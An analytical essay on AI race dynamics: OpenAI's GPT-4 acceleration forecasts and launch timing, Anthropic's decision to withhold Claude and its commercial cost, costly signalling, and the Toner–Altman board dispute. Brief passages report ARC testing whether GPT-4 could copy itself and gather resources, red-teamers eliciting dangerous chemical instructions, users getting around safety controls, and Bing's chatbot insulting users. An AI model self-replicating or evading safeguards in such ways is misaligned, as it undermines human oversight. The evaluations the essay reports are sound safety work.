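Almost everything public about the forecasts comes from a few paragraphs of OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and how the company tested for them. OpenAI used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings very powerful AI sooner. It wrote that each of these makes AI riskier for society. In a footnote, OpenAI quoted its charter's promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

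The three harms in the definition do not always occur together. If a release makes a competitor rush out a nearly finished product, the competitor may skip safety tests, but the underlying technology advances no faster. Another release might persuade investors to fund much larger models, which their developers then test thoroughly. Forecasters therefore have to break acceleration risk down into specific events. OpenAI wrote that it had asked about "concrete indicators" but did not list them.

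OpenAI called acceleration risk "one of the reasons" for spending months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. It did not say how important this reason was compared with the others, so outsiders can't tell how many of those months were meant to slow the race.

### Between August and March

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, began preparing the launch early that month and released the model on March 14, 2023, a little over seven months later. It has published two other figures for the time it spent on safety. In the first version of the GPT-4 system card, which is part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI wrote that this work took eight months. In a version of the report dated March 16, it had changed eight to six and added a footnote explaining that some safety work, such as tests of earlier versions of the model, had started sooner.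 OpenAI's own copy of the card still has the six-month figure, although the company edited the card again after releasing the image generator DALL·E 3 that autumn.

OpenAI did not explain the change. Its launch announcement also gave six months, so someone may simply have noticed that the two documents disagreed. The change matters little to the question of racing, because OpenAI left the August and March dates as they were. The more important question is how much of the time between those dates OpenAI would have needed anyway.

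"Finished training" probably refers to pretraining, since OpenAI kept training the model afterwards. It used RLHF, as it had for InstructGPT, to teach GPT-4 to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. To reduce false statements, it also trained the model on answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong, which it could only have collected after ChatGPT's release on November 30. So the GPT-4 released in March was a different model from the one OpenAI had in August.

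OpenAI found that the pretrained model did as well on average as the finished one on multiple-choice exam questions. Most of what would later impress competitors already existed in August, in a form that was hard to use. Even the outside experts OpenAI recruited to look for dangers struggled with the pretrained model, so they worked with an early version that had learned to follow instructions.

More than 50 of these experts tried to make GPT-4 misbehave, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risks. OpenAI used their findings to improve the model. When an expert got an early version to explain how to make a dangerous chemical, for example, OpenAI collected more training data on refusing such requests. OpenAI reports that the finished model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. On a test designed to provoke toxic language, GPT-4 produced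 it 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

Those figures compare two different models, so they can't show how much the extra months contributed. A better measure is accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. OpenAI's work to reduce false statements raised accuracy from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%.

Seven months was still too short for some tests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire money and other resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. But ARC had only early versions and could not train them further for the task, and the released model was better at some of the relevant skills. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test the final version before anyone could judge this risk reliably. OpenAI ran internal attack tests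 on the launch version on March 10, four days before release.

All this makes it hard to distinguish waiting from ordinary development. Kevin Roose's sources had said that OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, and it did so in March. If that was always the plan, OpenAI took its time over GPT-4 but didn't postpone a launch date. A less careful company could have launched a cruder model sooner, perhaps in the autumn of 2022, but even it would have needed some weeks or months to turn the raw model into a product.

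### What the forecasters predicted

OpenAI chose "expert" forecasters, meaning people with good measured records in forecasting competitions, where participants put probabilities on future events and organizers score them afterwards. It asked them how changes to the GPT-4 launch, including its timing, the communication strategy and the way OpenAI would sell the model, would affect the indicators of acceleration risk.

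The forecasters predicted that several measures would reduce acceleration. The two that OpenAI named were delaying GPT-4 by another six months and publicizing it less than GPT-3. OpenAI also asked the forecasters about different ways of selling the model but did not report what they thought.

Without numbers, these findings are not very informative. Few people would expect competitors to speed up because OpenAI launched later and said less about it. A company deciding whether to give up six months of sales needs to know whether the wait would hold rivals back by five months or by one week, and the published result is compatible with either. OpenAI also withheld:

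- the names and number of the forecasters
- the wording of the questions and the list of indicators
- the date when it asked them, which could have been before or after ChatGPT
- the probabilities, and how much the forecasters disagreed

The meaning of "a further six months" depends on when OpenAI asked the forecasters. If it asked in March 2023, they were recommending a launch in September. If it asked in the autumn of 2022, when it may have planned an earlier launch, it could have followed part of the advice by waiting until March. The system card's wording suggests that the six months were counted from the actual launch, but it isn't conclusive.

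The forecasters are anonymous, but the technical report credits four OpenAI employees with "acceleration forecasting": Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker. Kokotajlo resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and later became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. None of the four appears to have published the questions or the results.

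OpenAI could have published its forecasts without revealing much about the product. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a comparable pilot study with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. It asked how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. METR explained that such a speed-up would bring as much improvement every year as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. Readers can therefore understand what the forecasters were predicting, even if they disagree with that definition.

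METR had an easier task in one respect, because it asked about an outside event while OpenAI asked about its own options. If OpenAI had published a forecast that a delay would help a lot and then launched anyway, it would have been embarrassed.

### The study of international effects

OpenAI also concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect relations between countries by increasing demand for competing products abroad. This is the same effect ChatGPT had on Google, but across borders. People in a country without access to GPT-4 see what it can do and want something similar, which gives local companies a reason to build it.

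The study also produced what OpenAI called a lengthy list of conditions that can speed up AI development. OpenAI published four of them, without explaining how each one works. They are government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, existing export control agreements, and the know-how that scientists pass to each other in person. Export controls are meant to slow other countries down, but a country that cannot buy advanced chips has more reason to develop its own.

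No single company controls any of these four conditions. OpenAI could choose when to launch GPT-4, but it could not stop a government from subsidizing a competitor. If these conditions matter a great deal, one developer's delay has less effect than it would in a market with only two or three companies.

### How such a forecast works

A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each choice the decision-maker might make. OpenAI's real questions are secret, so this example is invented. Suppose OpenAI asks three forecasters in early 2023 how likely another company is to release a model as good as GPT-4 by the end of the year.

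| If OpenAI launches GPT-4 (invented numbers) | Ana | Ben | Carla | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In March, with a lot of publicity | 30% | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| In March, quietly | 28% | 36% | 54% | 36% |
| In September, with a lot of publicity | 15% | 25% | 45% | 25% |

The predicted effect of a choice is the difference between two rows:

*effect of waiting = 25% − 40% = −15 percentage points*

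*effect of a quiet launch = 36% − 40% = −4 percentage points*

In this example, waiting helps almost four times as much as a quiet launch, but it also costs OpenAI six months of revenue. The company can now weigh the 15-point reduction against that lost revenue. The forecast has to use a fixed date, because if it covered the twelve months after GPT-4's launch, a later launch would automatically give rivals a later deadline.

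OpenAI could also ask forecasters for dates instead of probabilities. Suppose they expect a rival to catch up in February 2024 if GPT-4 launches in March 2023, and in April 2024 if it launches in September 2023. The six-month wait would then make the rival catch up two months later, and those two months are the counterfactual delay.

Forecasters can easily answer a different question from the one the company meant to ask. Ben might think that OpenAI would wait until September only if it discovered a serious flaw in GPT-4, and that competitors would then probably hit the same flaw. His 25% would partly reflect that flaw rather than the effect of waiting. To avoid this, the company has to ask what would happen if it waited only to slow the race. OpenAI said its questions were about the effects of changing the launch, which suggests that it understood the problem, but we would need the exact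 wording to judge how well it dealt with it.

### Why nobody can score the forecasts

Organizers of forecasting competitions often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. They count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. Suppose that OpenAI launches in March with a lot of publicity and no rival catches up by the end of the year. Ben had given this event a 40% chance, so his score is:

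*(0.40 − 0)² = 0.16*

A hypothetical fourth forecaster, Dev, also says 40% if the launch is in March, but 39% if it is in September. Dev gets the same score as Ben, 0.16, even though Ben thinks waiting makes a large difference and Dev thinks it makes almost none. The September forecasts never get a score because the September launch never happens.

Even the score for the March launch is weak evidence about either of them. An event with a 40% probability fails to happen 60% of the time, so a single outcome can't show whether 40% was a good estimate. With dozens of indicators, OpenAI could at least have checked how well its forecasters predicted the consequences of the actual launch. Good predictions would have been indirect evidence that their other estimates deserved attention.

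OpenAI responded sensibly to this difficulty by choosing forecasters with strong records. But forecasters mostly earn such records on questions that somebody can later check. It is uncertain how well their skill carries over to predicting the effects of one company's decision in a new industry, where there are few similar cases to learn from. OpenAI called its approach "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

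### Did OpenAI follow the advice?

OpenAI did not wait another six months after March and did not explain why. In the GPT-4 system card, it described the launch in general terms as a balance between reducing risk, allowing beneficial uses and learning from how people use the model.

There are reasonable arguments for that choice. By March 2023 the chatbot race was under way, so waiting could achieve less than a year earlier. OpenAI had also just seen the value of learning from users, whose complaints about ChatGPT's false answers had helped it improve GPT-4. It had commercial reasons too, since a company with a much better model than its rivals loses sales every month it waits.

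The argument for waiting was that GPT-4 was much better than any other model available to the public, so its release was more likely to push rivals into action. Another six months would also have let ARC test the final model. OpenAI may have weighed all this carefully, but it published the forecast that favored waiting without explaining why it released the model anyway.

OpenAI did not launch GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. It introduced GPT-3 in a research paper in May 2020 and then gave selected developers access. Greg Brockman demonstrated GPT-4 on a public livestream, and paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it the same day. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% right, and the best language model from another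 developer got 70.7%.

OpenAI did keep the model's size and training methods secret, which made copying harder. But it published something else that was useful to competitors: evidence that they could predict the results of a large training run in advance. OpenAI trained much smaller models, using 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, and fitted a curve to their results:

*L(C) = aCᵇ + c*

Here, *C* is the computing power used in training and *L* is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* come from the small models. The loss falls as computing power grows, but never below *c*. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the final loss very accurately. It also correctly predicted GPT-4's success rate on most groups of problems in a programming test.

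Researchers had known for years that such curves existed, but competitors now learned that the curve still held for the most capable model in the world. That made an expensive training run look less risky. A developer worried about acceleration would want to keep this kind of information to itself. OpenAI published it for a safety reason, arguing that people can make better decisions about a dangerous capability if they can anticipate it.

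### Why quiet launches have limits

The quiet publicity that the forecasters advised had already failed to prevent a race once before GPT-4 came out, when ChatGPT launched quietly and set one off anyway. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that it had learned from "recent deployments" that quiet communication can have a limited effect, particularly "when novel accessible capabilities are concerned." It did not name ChatGPT, but ChatGPT fits that description better than any other launch.

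ChatGPT's accessibility was an important reason it drew so much attention. Two days before ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a closely related model that developers could build into their own software. It drew much less attention. Ordinary people could not easily try it, and those who could were mostly already familiar with language models. ChatGPT offered similar abilities in a free chat window, so its users publicized it. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT came out before most people had time to notice text-davinci-003, but earlier models for developers had also caused little excitement.

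A quiet launch works best for a product that few people can use, but such a product would probably not have started a public race anyway. A quiet launch can still keep a model out of the news for a few weeks. Hiding a model from competitors is harder, because their researchers follow each other's releases closely and can test any model they can buy.

OpenAI could hardly have launched GPT-4 quietly in March 2023, when tens of millions of people were using ChatGPT and journalists were waiting for its successor. It could have left out the livestream and some of the exam results, but the first subscribers to try the model would have posted their own comparisons within hours. Less publicity may have helped, as the forecasters expected, but perhaps not much, as OpenAI believed.

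### Bing had GPT-4 first

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group access to a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot. It said the chatbot ran on a new OpenAI model more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT. On March 14, Microsoft confirmed that the model was a version of GPT-4 adapted for search.

The public therefore first got access to GPT-4 about six months after August, rather than seven, so the official launch date is a poor measure of how long OpenAI kept the model from the public. OpenAI knew of the plan for the early release and helped with it. In the technical report, it thanked the Bing team and Microsoft's safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment."

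Bing's chatbot also undid some of the benefit of the extra safety work. In long conversations, it insulted users and declared its love for Kevin Roose, who published the exchange in The New York Times. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation. OpenAI kept testing its own version of GPT-4 for almost another month. When two companies have access to the same model, the more cautious one can't control how carefully the other launches its product.

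Microsoft openly wanted a race. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond and wanted people to know that "we made them dance." Microsoft, OpenAI's own partner, was thus pursuing a strategy that could cause three of the harms OpenAI had grouped under acceleration risk. Waiting until March to release GPT-4 under OpenAI's name could do little to counter that strategy.

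### Did rivals slow down?

Other companies launched or announced a series of products within about six weeks in early 2023, which suggests that OpenAI's delay had not calmed the race.

| Date in 2023 | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| February 6 | Google | Announced its chatbot Bard and gave it to selected testers |
| February 7 | Microsoft | Opened the new Bing, running GPT-4, to a limited group |
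| February 24 | Meta | Offered its LLaMA language models to researchers |
| March 14 | OpenAI | Launched GPT-4 |
| March 14 | Anthropic | Launched Claude |
| March 14 | Google | Announced access for developers to its PaLM language model |
| March 16 | Baidu | Presented its chatbot Ernie Bot |
| March 21 | Google | Opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain |

Google announced Bard one day before Microsoft's event, in such a hurry that its advertisement contained a factual error about a space telescope. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value when the mistake became known. Baidu's chatbot fits OpenAI's prediction about demand for competing products in other countries, although Baidu began preparing it before GPT-4 came out.

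These dates are good evidence that competitors were hurrying, but they are poor evidence of GPT-4's effect. Google and Baidu had announced their chatbots by February 7, before outsiders had used the new Bing for long. They were responding mainly to ChatGPT. Anthropic launched Claude on the same day as GPT-4, perhaps by coincidence or in reaction to news of OpenAI's plans, but it had already been testing Claude with outside companies for months.

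The delay may have had a smaller effect that isn't visible in the March launch dates. If OpenAI had released a rough GPT-4 in October 2022, competitors would have seen a much stronger model about four months before they could see one in Bing, and they might have started work on an equivalent sooner. Google and Anthropic each took about a year after GPT-4's launch to release a model of roughly its standard. Google released Gemini Ultra in February 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus a month later.

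As a rough estimate, waiting another six months to release GPT-4 would have delayed rivals by up to six months if they only began to build models of its standard after seeing it, and if Microsoft had also held Bing back. If ChatGPT already had them working as fast as they could, the wait would have delayed them by almost nothing. The delay would probably have been closer to the lower end, since Google had changed its plans within days of ChatGPT's launch. But GPT-4 may have added some pressure. Google merged its two AI laboratories in April 2023, five weeks after GPT-4 came out.

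The same reasoning applies to the months that OpenAI did wait to release GPT-4. The delay could have held back the race only until November 30, 2022, when OpenAI started it by releasing ChatGPT. After that, the delay withheld only the proof that a considerably better model was possible. Withholding that proof also concealed less than before, because anyone who used ChatGPT could guess that OpenAI was working on something stronger.

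OpenAI's approach may have had more influence on what other companies published. When Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023, it also left out the model's size and design details, although it had published the size of the first PaLM a year earlier. When companies publish less, competitors take longer to copy each other, which reduces one part of acceleration risk, but outside researchers also find it harder to check whether a model is safe.

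## What did withholding Claude cost Anthropic commercially?

By withholding Claude, Anthropic probably lost its best chance of leading the consumer chatbot market, which ChatGPT has dominated since its launch. The setback to the company as a whole looks temporary, because Anthropic caught up by selling to businesses, and by June 2026 investors valued it more highly than OpenAI. Nobody has measured what an earlier release would have been worth, and no published calculation supports the estimates people quote.

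### The estimates

Perrigo wrote in 2024 that the decision to withhold Claude "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars." He did not specify whether he meant lost sales, lost investment or a lower company valuation, which are very different amounts. In the same article, Dario Amodei called the decision probably right but "not totally clear-cut," though he was judging the decision as a whole and did not estimate its cost.

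Amodei was more direct on Nikhil Kamath's podcast in February 2026, where he said that waiting had been "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that," NDTV reported. He gave no figure. Amodei knows his company's finances better than any journalist does, but he also has a reason to describe the sacrifice as large, since a larger sacrifice earns Anthropic more credit for restraint. That same month, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

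### Users, revenue and valuation

Anthropic first published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to go public. The revenue figures below for 2023 and 2024 come from an AI-written summary of that filing, published by Hetzscholdt (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. The summary's 2025 figure matches Sacra's. OpenAI was still private in November 2026, so its revenue and valuation figures come from press reports and are less reliable.

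| | Early 2023 | 2024 | Late 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's users | Invited testers | Not disclosed | Tens of millions | About 40 million customers |
| ChatGPT's users | More than 30 million | About 300 million a week | 800 million a week | More than 1 billion a week (August) |
| Anthropic's revenue | $41 million (all of 2023) | $386 million | $4.6 billion (all of 2025) | $33.2 billion (January to September) |
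| OpenAI's revenue | $200 million (forecast for 2023, which it beat) | About $3.7 billion | About $13 billion (all of 2025) | No published accounts |
| Anthropic's valuation | About $4 billion | $61.5 billion (March 2025) | $183 billion | About $1.75 trillion |
| OpenAI's valuation | About $29 billion | $300 billion (March 2025) | $500 billion | About $1 trillion (its target in June) |

OpenAI was worth roughly seven times as much as Anthropic in early 2023, five times as much in March 2025 and less than three times as much in late 2025. Anthropic's valuation then passed OpenAI's, as The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* noted in June 2026. OpenAI's revenue was nearly ten times Anthropic's in 2024 and about three times Anthropic's in 2025.

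Anthropic remained far behind in consumer use. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott said Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform."

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not fully comparable, because the companies count sales through partners differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud service and Amazon keeps $25. Anthropic counts $100 as revenue and treats the $25 as a cost. OpenAI subtracts what it pays Microsoft before counting revenue, so its method would count the same sale as $75. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in April 2026 that OpenAI considered Anthropic's figures inflated,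 Inside Retail reports. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practice, because it is the seller and the cloud companies only distribute its product.

The difference is large but cannot explain Anthropic's growth. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported. If those companies kept a quarter of it, which is an invented share, Anthropic's $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026 would shrink as follows:

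*$17 billion − (½ × ¼ × $17 billion) ≈ $14.9 billion*

That is about an eighth less. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about twelve times its level a year earlier, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

### How Anthropic caught up

Reuters judged, in an investigation republished by Inside Retail, that Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025), Amodei recalled of the company's start, "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money." So by withholding Claude in 2022, Anthropic gave up an opportunity it had not yet worked out how to use.

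Anthropic's first customers were businesses. By March 2023 a few companies had already spent months trying out Claude, including DuckDuckGo (a search engine), Quora (a site where users answer each other's questions) and Notion (software for notes and team projects). Singh, in *Anthropic*, argues that this gave the company a way to reach users without competing directly with ChatGPT, because people who already had a chatbot they liked would also use Claude if it appeared inside a product where they were already working.

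Programming turned this into a very large business. Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, in February 2025. That summer, Anthropic told investors it had $3.1 billion in revenue from APIs, the connections through which other companies build AI models into their own products, and OpenAI told investors it had $2.9 billion. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had about a third of the business market and OpenAI had 25%. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the survey, but Kahn also found large companies that had chosen Claude over OpenAI's models. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main investors, switched to Claude for some work in Excel and PowerPoint because Claude did the job better.

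Reuters dates the turning point to late 2025, when Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI developer to sell shares on the stock market. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, a record for a debut. The shares closed that day at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

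The decision to withhold Claude does not account for all of the three years. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after seeing OpenAI succeed with them. Anthropic had fallen behind in research on these models, and launching a chatbot earlier would have helped only indirectly, by bringing in more money and staff.

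### Could Anthropic have served the public?

Anthropic had about 50 employees in the summer of 2022, and Tom Brown later said its infrastructure was not ready. A public chatbot needs people to handle outages, abuse and payments. But Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023, more than six months after it launched Claude, so a fairly small company could run a public chatbot, although Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT.

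Money would have been tight but perhaps sufficient. Anthropic had raised about $704 million by then: $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in April 2022. OpenAI's expected loss for 2022 alone was more than three quarters of that. Suppose that running one conversation cost two cents and the public held ten million conversations a day:

*10,000,000 × $0.02 × 365 = $73 million a year*

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that Anthropic could have paid for a popular free chatbot for a year or two, but would have had less money left to train its next models.

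If Anthropic had released Claude in 2022, it might have had more trouble than OpenAI getting enough computing power quickly. OpenAI could rely on Microsoft's data centers when demand for ChatGPT surged, while Anthropic did not yet have Amazon or Google as an investor. Anthropic has not disclosed how much computing power it had that year. It could have limited demand with a waiting list or by charging for access, but those restrictions would have made Claude less likely to win over the public.

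A successful launch could also have attracted a rich partner, as ChatGPT helped OpenAI do with Microsoft. Anthropic needed such a partner more than it knew in August. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had led its April funding round, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt nineteen days before ChatGPT came out. If Anthropic had launched Claude in the summer, it might have had several months to find new backers before FTX collapsed.

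### Would Claude have kept the lead?

Even a popular Claude would soon have faced competition. OpenAI would probably have released its own chatbot within weeks or a few months, and it had GPT-4 ready by March 2023. Anthropic would have needed to get users into the habit of using Claude before a larger company released a better model.

Later events suggest that such habits are strong. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, Perrigo writes, it was by some measures the most capable publicly available model, but ChatGPT kept its lead among consumers. This supports Amodei's view that Anthropic lost something in 2022 that was hard to win back.

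Google's experience suggests that a company can release a chatbot late and still attract many users. It opened Bard to the public a week after Anthropic launched Claude, and Bard's successor, Gemini, passed one billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Sacra. But Google can put Gemini into its search engine, the Chrome browser and Android phones, while Anthropic had no popular product through which to introduce Claude. Releasing a chatbot first was probably Anthropic's only realistic way to reach hundreds of millions of people, which makes the lost opportunity more valuable even if the chance of success was small.

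Anthropic might also have been unwilling to take the steps needed to keep a mass audience. Amodei told Kahn that consumer companies tend to make money from attention through advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. He said this after his business strategy had succeeded, so this view may partly be hindsight. Still, Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertising, while OpenAI has begun testing ads in ChatGPT to earn money from people who pay little or nothing.

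### How large was the loss?

A rough way to test the claim of "billions" is to ask how likely Claude was to take ChatGPT's place, and how much that place was worth:

*expected loss = chance of taking ChatGPT's place × gap between OpenAI and Anthropic*

Suppose launching first would have given Anthropic a 10% chance of taking OpenAI's lead. OpenAI's 2024 revenue was about $3.3 billion higher than Anthropic's, so the expected loss that year was about $330 million. The valuation gap in March 2025 was about $240 billion, so the expected loss in company value was about $24 billion. Perrigo's estimate is therefore easy to defend if he meant the value of the company, but harder if he meant sales up to 2024. Even if the 10% is right, both results are probably too high, because the formula treats OpenAI's whole lead as the reward for launching first, when OpenAI also had more staff, more money and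 GPT-4.

By the middle of 2026 the valuation gap had reversed, so the formula no longer works. Withholding Claude still left Anthropic worse off only if a successful consumer chatbot would have made the company worth even more. That is possible, but serving a mass audience might have drawn effort away from programming tools, where most of Anthropic's recovery began.

If withholding Claude kept Anthropic's valuation down, its early shareholders suffered a lasting loss, because a company that raises money at a lower valuation has to give new investors a larger share of itself. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, so the new investors received about 7% of the company. At OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion, the same money would have bought less than 3%.

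The lack of a large consumer business also leaves Anthropic dependent on big buyers. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, while subscriptions provided only 21%. The three cloud companies that bring in nearly half of its revenue also compete with it. Sacra notes that businesses often use both Claude and OpenAI's models and move work between them when a better model comes out.

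Anthropic felt the effects of withholding Claude in the third quarter of 2026, when its quarterly revenue growth fell to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter, and it returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the weak quarter partly to Claude models that people disliked and a strong new model from OpenAI, though he expected growth to pick up again. Hundreds of millions of regular users might have made Anthropic's income steadier, since individuals seem slower than businesses to change chatbots.

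But OpenAI's large audience did not protect it from Anthropic's competition. Reuters reports that OpenAI has focused more on business software and moved more resources into Codex, its own programming tool.

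## Did restraint earn Anthropic trust or influence?

Withholding Claude improved Anthropic's reputation among AI safety researchers, but there is little sign that it gave the company influence over governments or competitors. Anthropic did not announce the decision in 2022, so few outsiders could give it credit until *Core views* described the decision in March 2023. The best-known assessment appeared that October in a think tank report co-written by Helen Toner, an OpenAI board member. Her praise for Anthropic started a dispute with Sam Altman a few weeks before the board fired him.

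### What makes a signal credible?

AI developers generally say they care about safety, so saying it is weak evidence that they do. Quek (2020) explains in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that sincere people can set themselves apart with a costly signal, an action that requires a sacrifice a bluffer would probably refuse to make.

Suppose a company has a chatbot ready but waits to release it. Waiting costs *c* in lost sales and earns *r* in reputation, for example by attracting staff. A company that cares only about money waits if *r* is larger than *c*. A company that also wants to avoid a race gets an additional benefit from waiting, *v*. Waiting distinguishes the two companies only when:

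*r < c < r + v*

Say that waiting costs $100 million and earns $20 million in reputation, and that the cautious company values avoiding a race at $150 million. Then only the cautious company waits. If the reputation were worth $200 million, both would wait and outsiders would learn nothing. (All these numbers are invented.)

Political scientists had long studied two kinds of costly signal, actions that are costly up front and promises that would be costly to break. Quek noticed that these differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining timing and dependence in the other two possible ways gives two more kinds. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, the October 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner.

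| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Can the sender avoid the cost or recover it? | CSET's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, by keeping its word | Publicly promising to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Up front | No | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Accounting for the use of AI chips in data centers over time |
| Reducible costs | Up front | Yes, it can earn the cost back over time | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

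One act can combine several of these four mechanisms. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, Quek writes, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made a sender more credible only when the costs were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low.

### How the report compared Anthropic with OpenAI

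Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classified the delay of Claude as an installment cost, because Anthropic accepted losing future revenue that it could not recover. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, they wrote that Anthropic had shown "its willingness to avoid exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to cause. They thought Anthropic wanted to promote better industry norms rather than win the money back later through a larger market share.

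The classification fits Anthropic's position in the summer of 2022, when the losses still lay ahead, but it fits outsiders' view less well. Quek separates installment costs that a sender is locked into from those it can stop incurring, and says the second kind may need a binding promise to be credible. Anthropic could stop its losses at any time by releasing Claude, and it had made no public promise to wait. It was already deploying Claude when it told the public about the delay, so outsiders were judging losses that Anthropic had mostly finished incurring.

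Anthropic's motive for delaying Claude is also uncertain. In *Core views*, Anthropic had said only that it used Claude for safety research, so the idea that it aimed to improve industry norms was largely the three researchers' interpretation. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that "not all signals are intentional", and the Claude delay may be an example. Anthropic could have decided for its own reasons and learned later that others admired the decision.

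The report's other example was the GPT-4 system card. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that researchers received the card well but that it did less to convince people of OpenAI's general commitment to safety. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT four months earlier without publishing comparable tests, presumably because many customers were already using the underlying model. In the rush that followed ChatGPT's launch, Google created a "green lane" to get products through its safety and ethics reviews faster. OpenAI also faced criticism over copyright, the working conditions of its data labelers, and how easily users could get around its safety controls.

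This is a reasonable way to judge a signal, since a company's other actions may contradict it. But Anthropic also acted in ways that contradicted its signal. It published detailed instructions for training a chat assistant in April 2022, and it launched Claude on the same day as GPT-4. Those actions did far less to start a race than ChatGPT did. The report's ranking of the two companies therefore still seems right, though the contrast between them was less clear than its conclusion suggests.

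### The dispute at OpenAI

Altman complained to Toner that the report was dangerous for OpenAI, especially while the Federal Trade Commission was scrutinizing the company, according to New York Times reporting summarized in The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023). Toner defended it as academic work. Altman told colleagues in an email that he and Toner disagreed about the damage, and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

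Altman then spoke to other directors individually about replacing Toner. When they compared notes, they found that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal, according to a New Yorker source cited by The Decoder. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. But Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a later deposition that publishing the report was "a strange thing for her to do" and that he had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board.

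Sutskever nevertheless joined Toner and two other directors in firing Altman on November 17, 2023. Altman returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner lost her board seat.

After leaving OpenAI's board, Toner wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", Fortune (2023) reported. Columbia Journalism Review noted that some observers thought she wanted the company to slow down, and the sequence of events can make the crisis look like a fight over whether OpenAI should release models more slowly.

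Toner later said the press had "way overplayed" the report (quoted in Marcus, *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*). By her account, the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman, and he damaged its trust by lying to directors to get rid of her (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In video testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, she spoke of a "pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause" (Newsday). Tasha McCauley, another director who voted to fire Altman, told the same court about dishonesty, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

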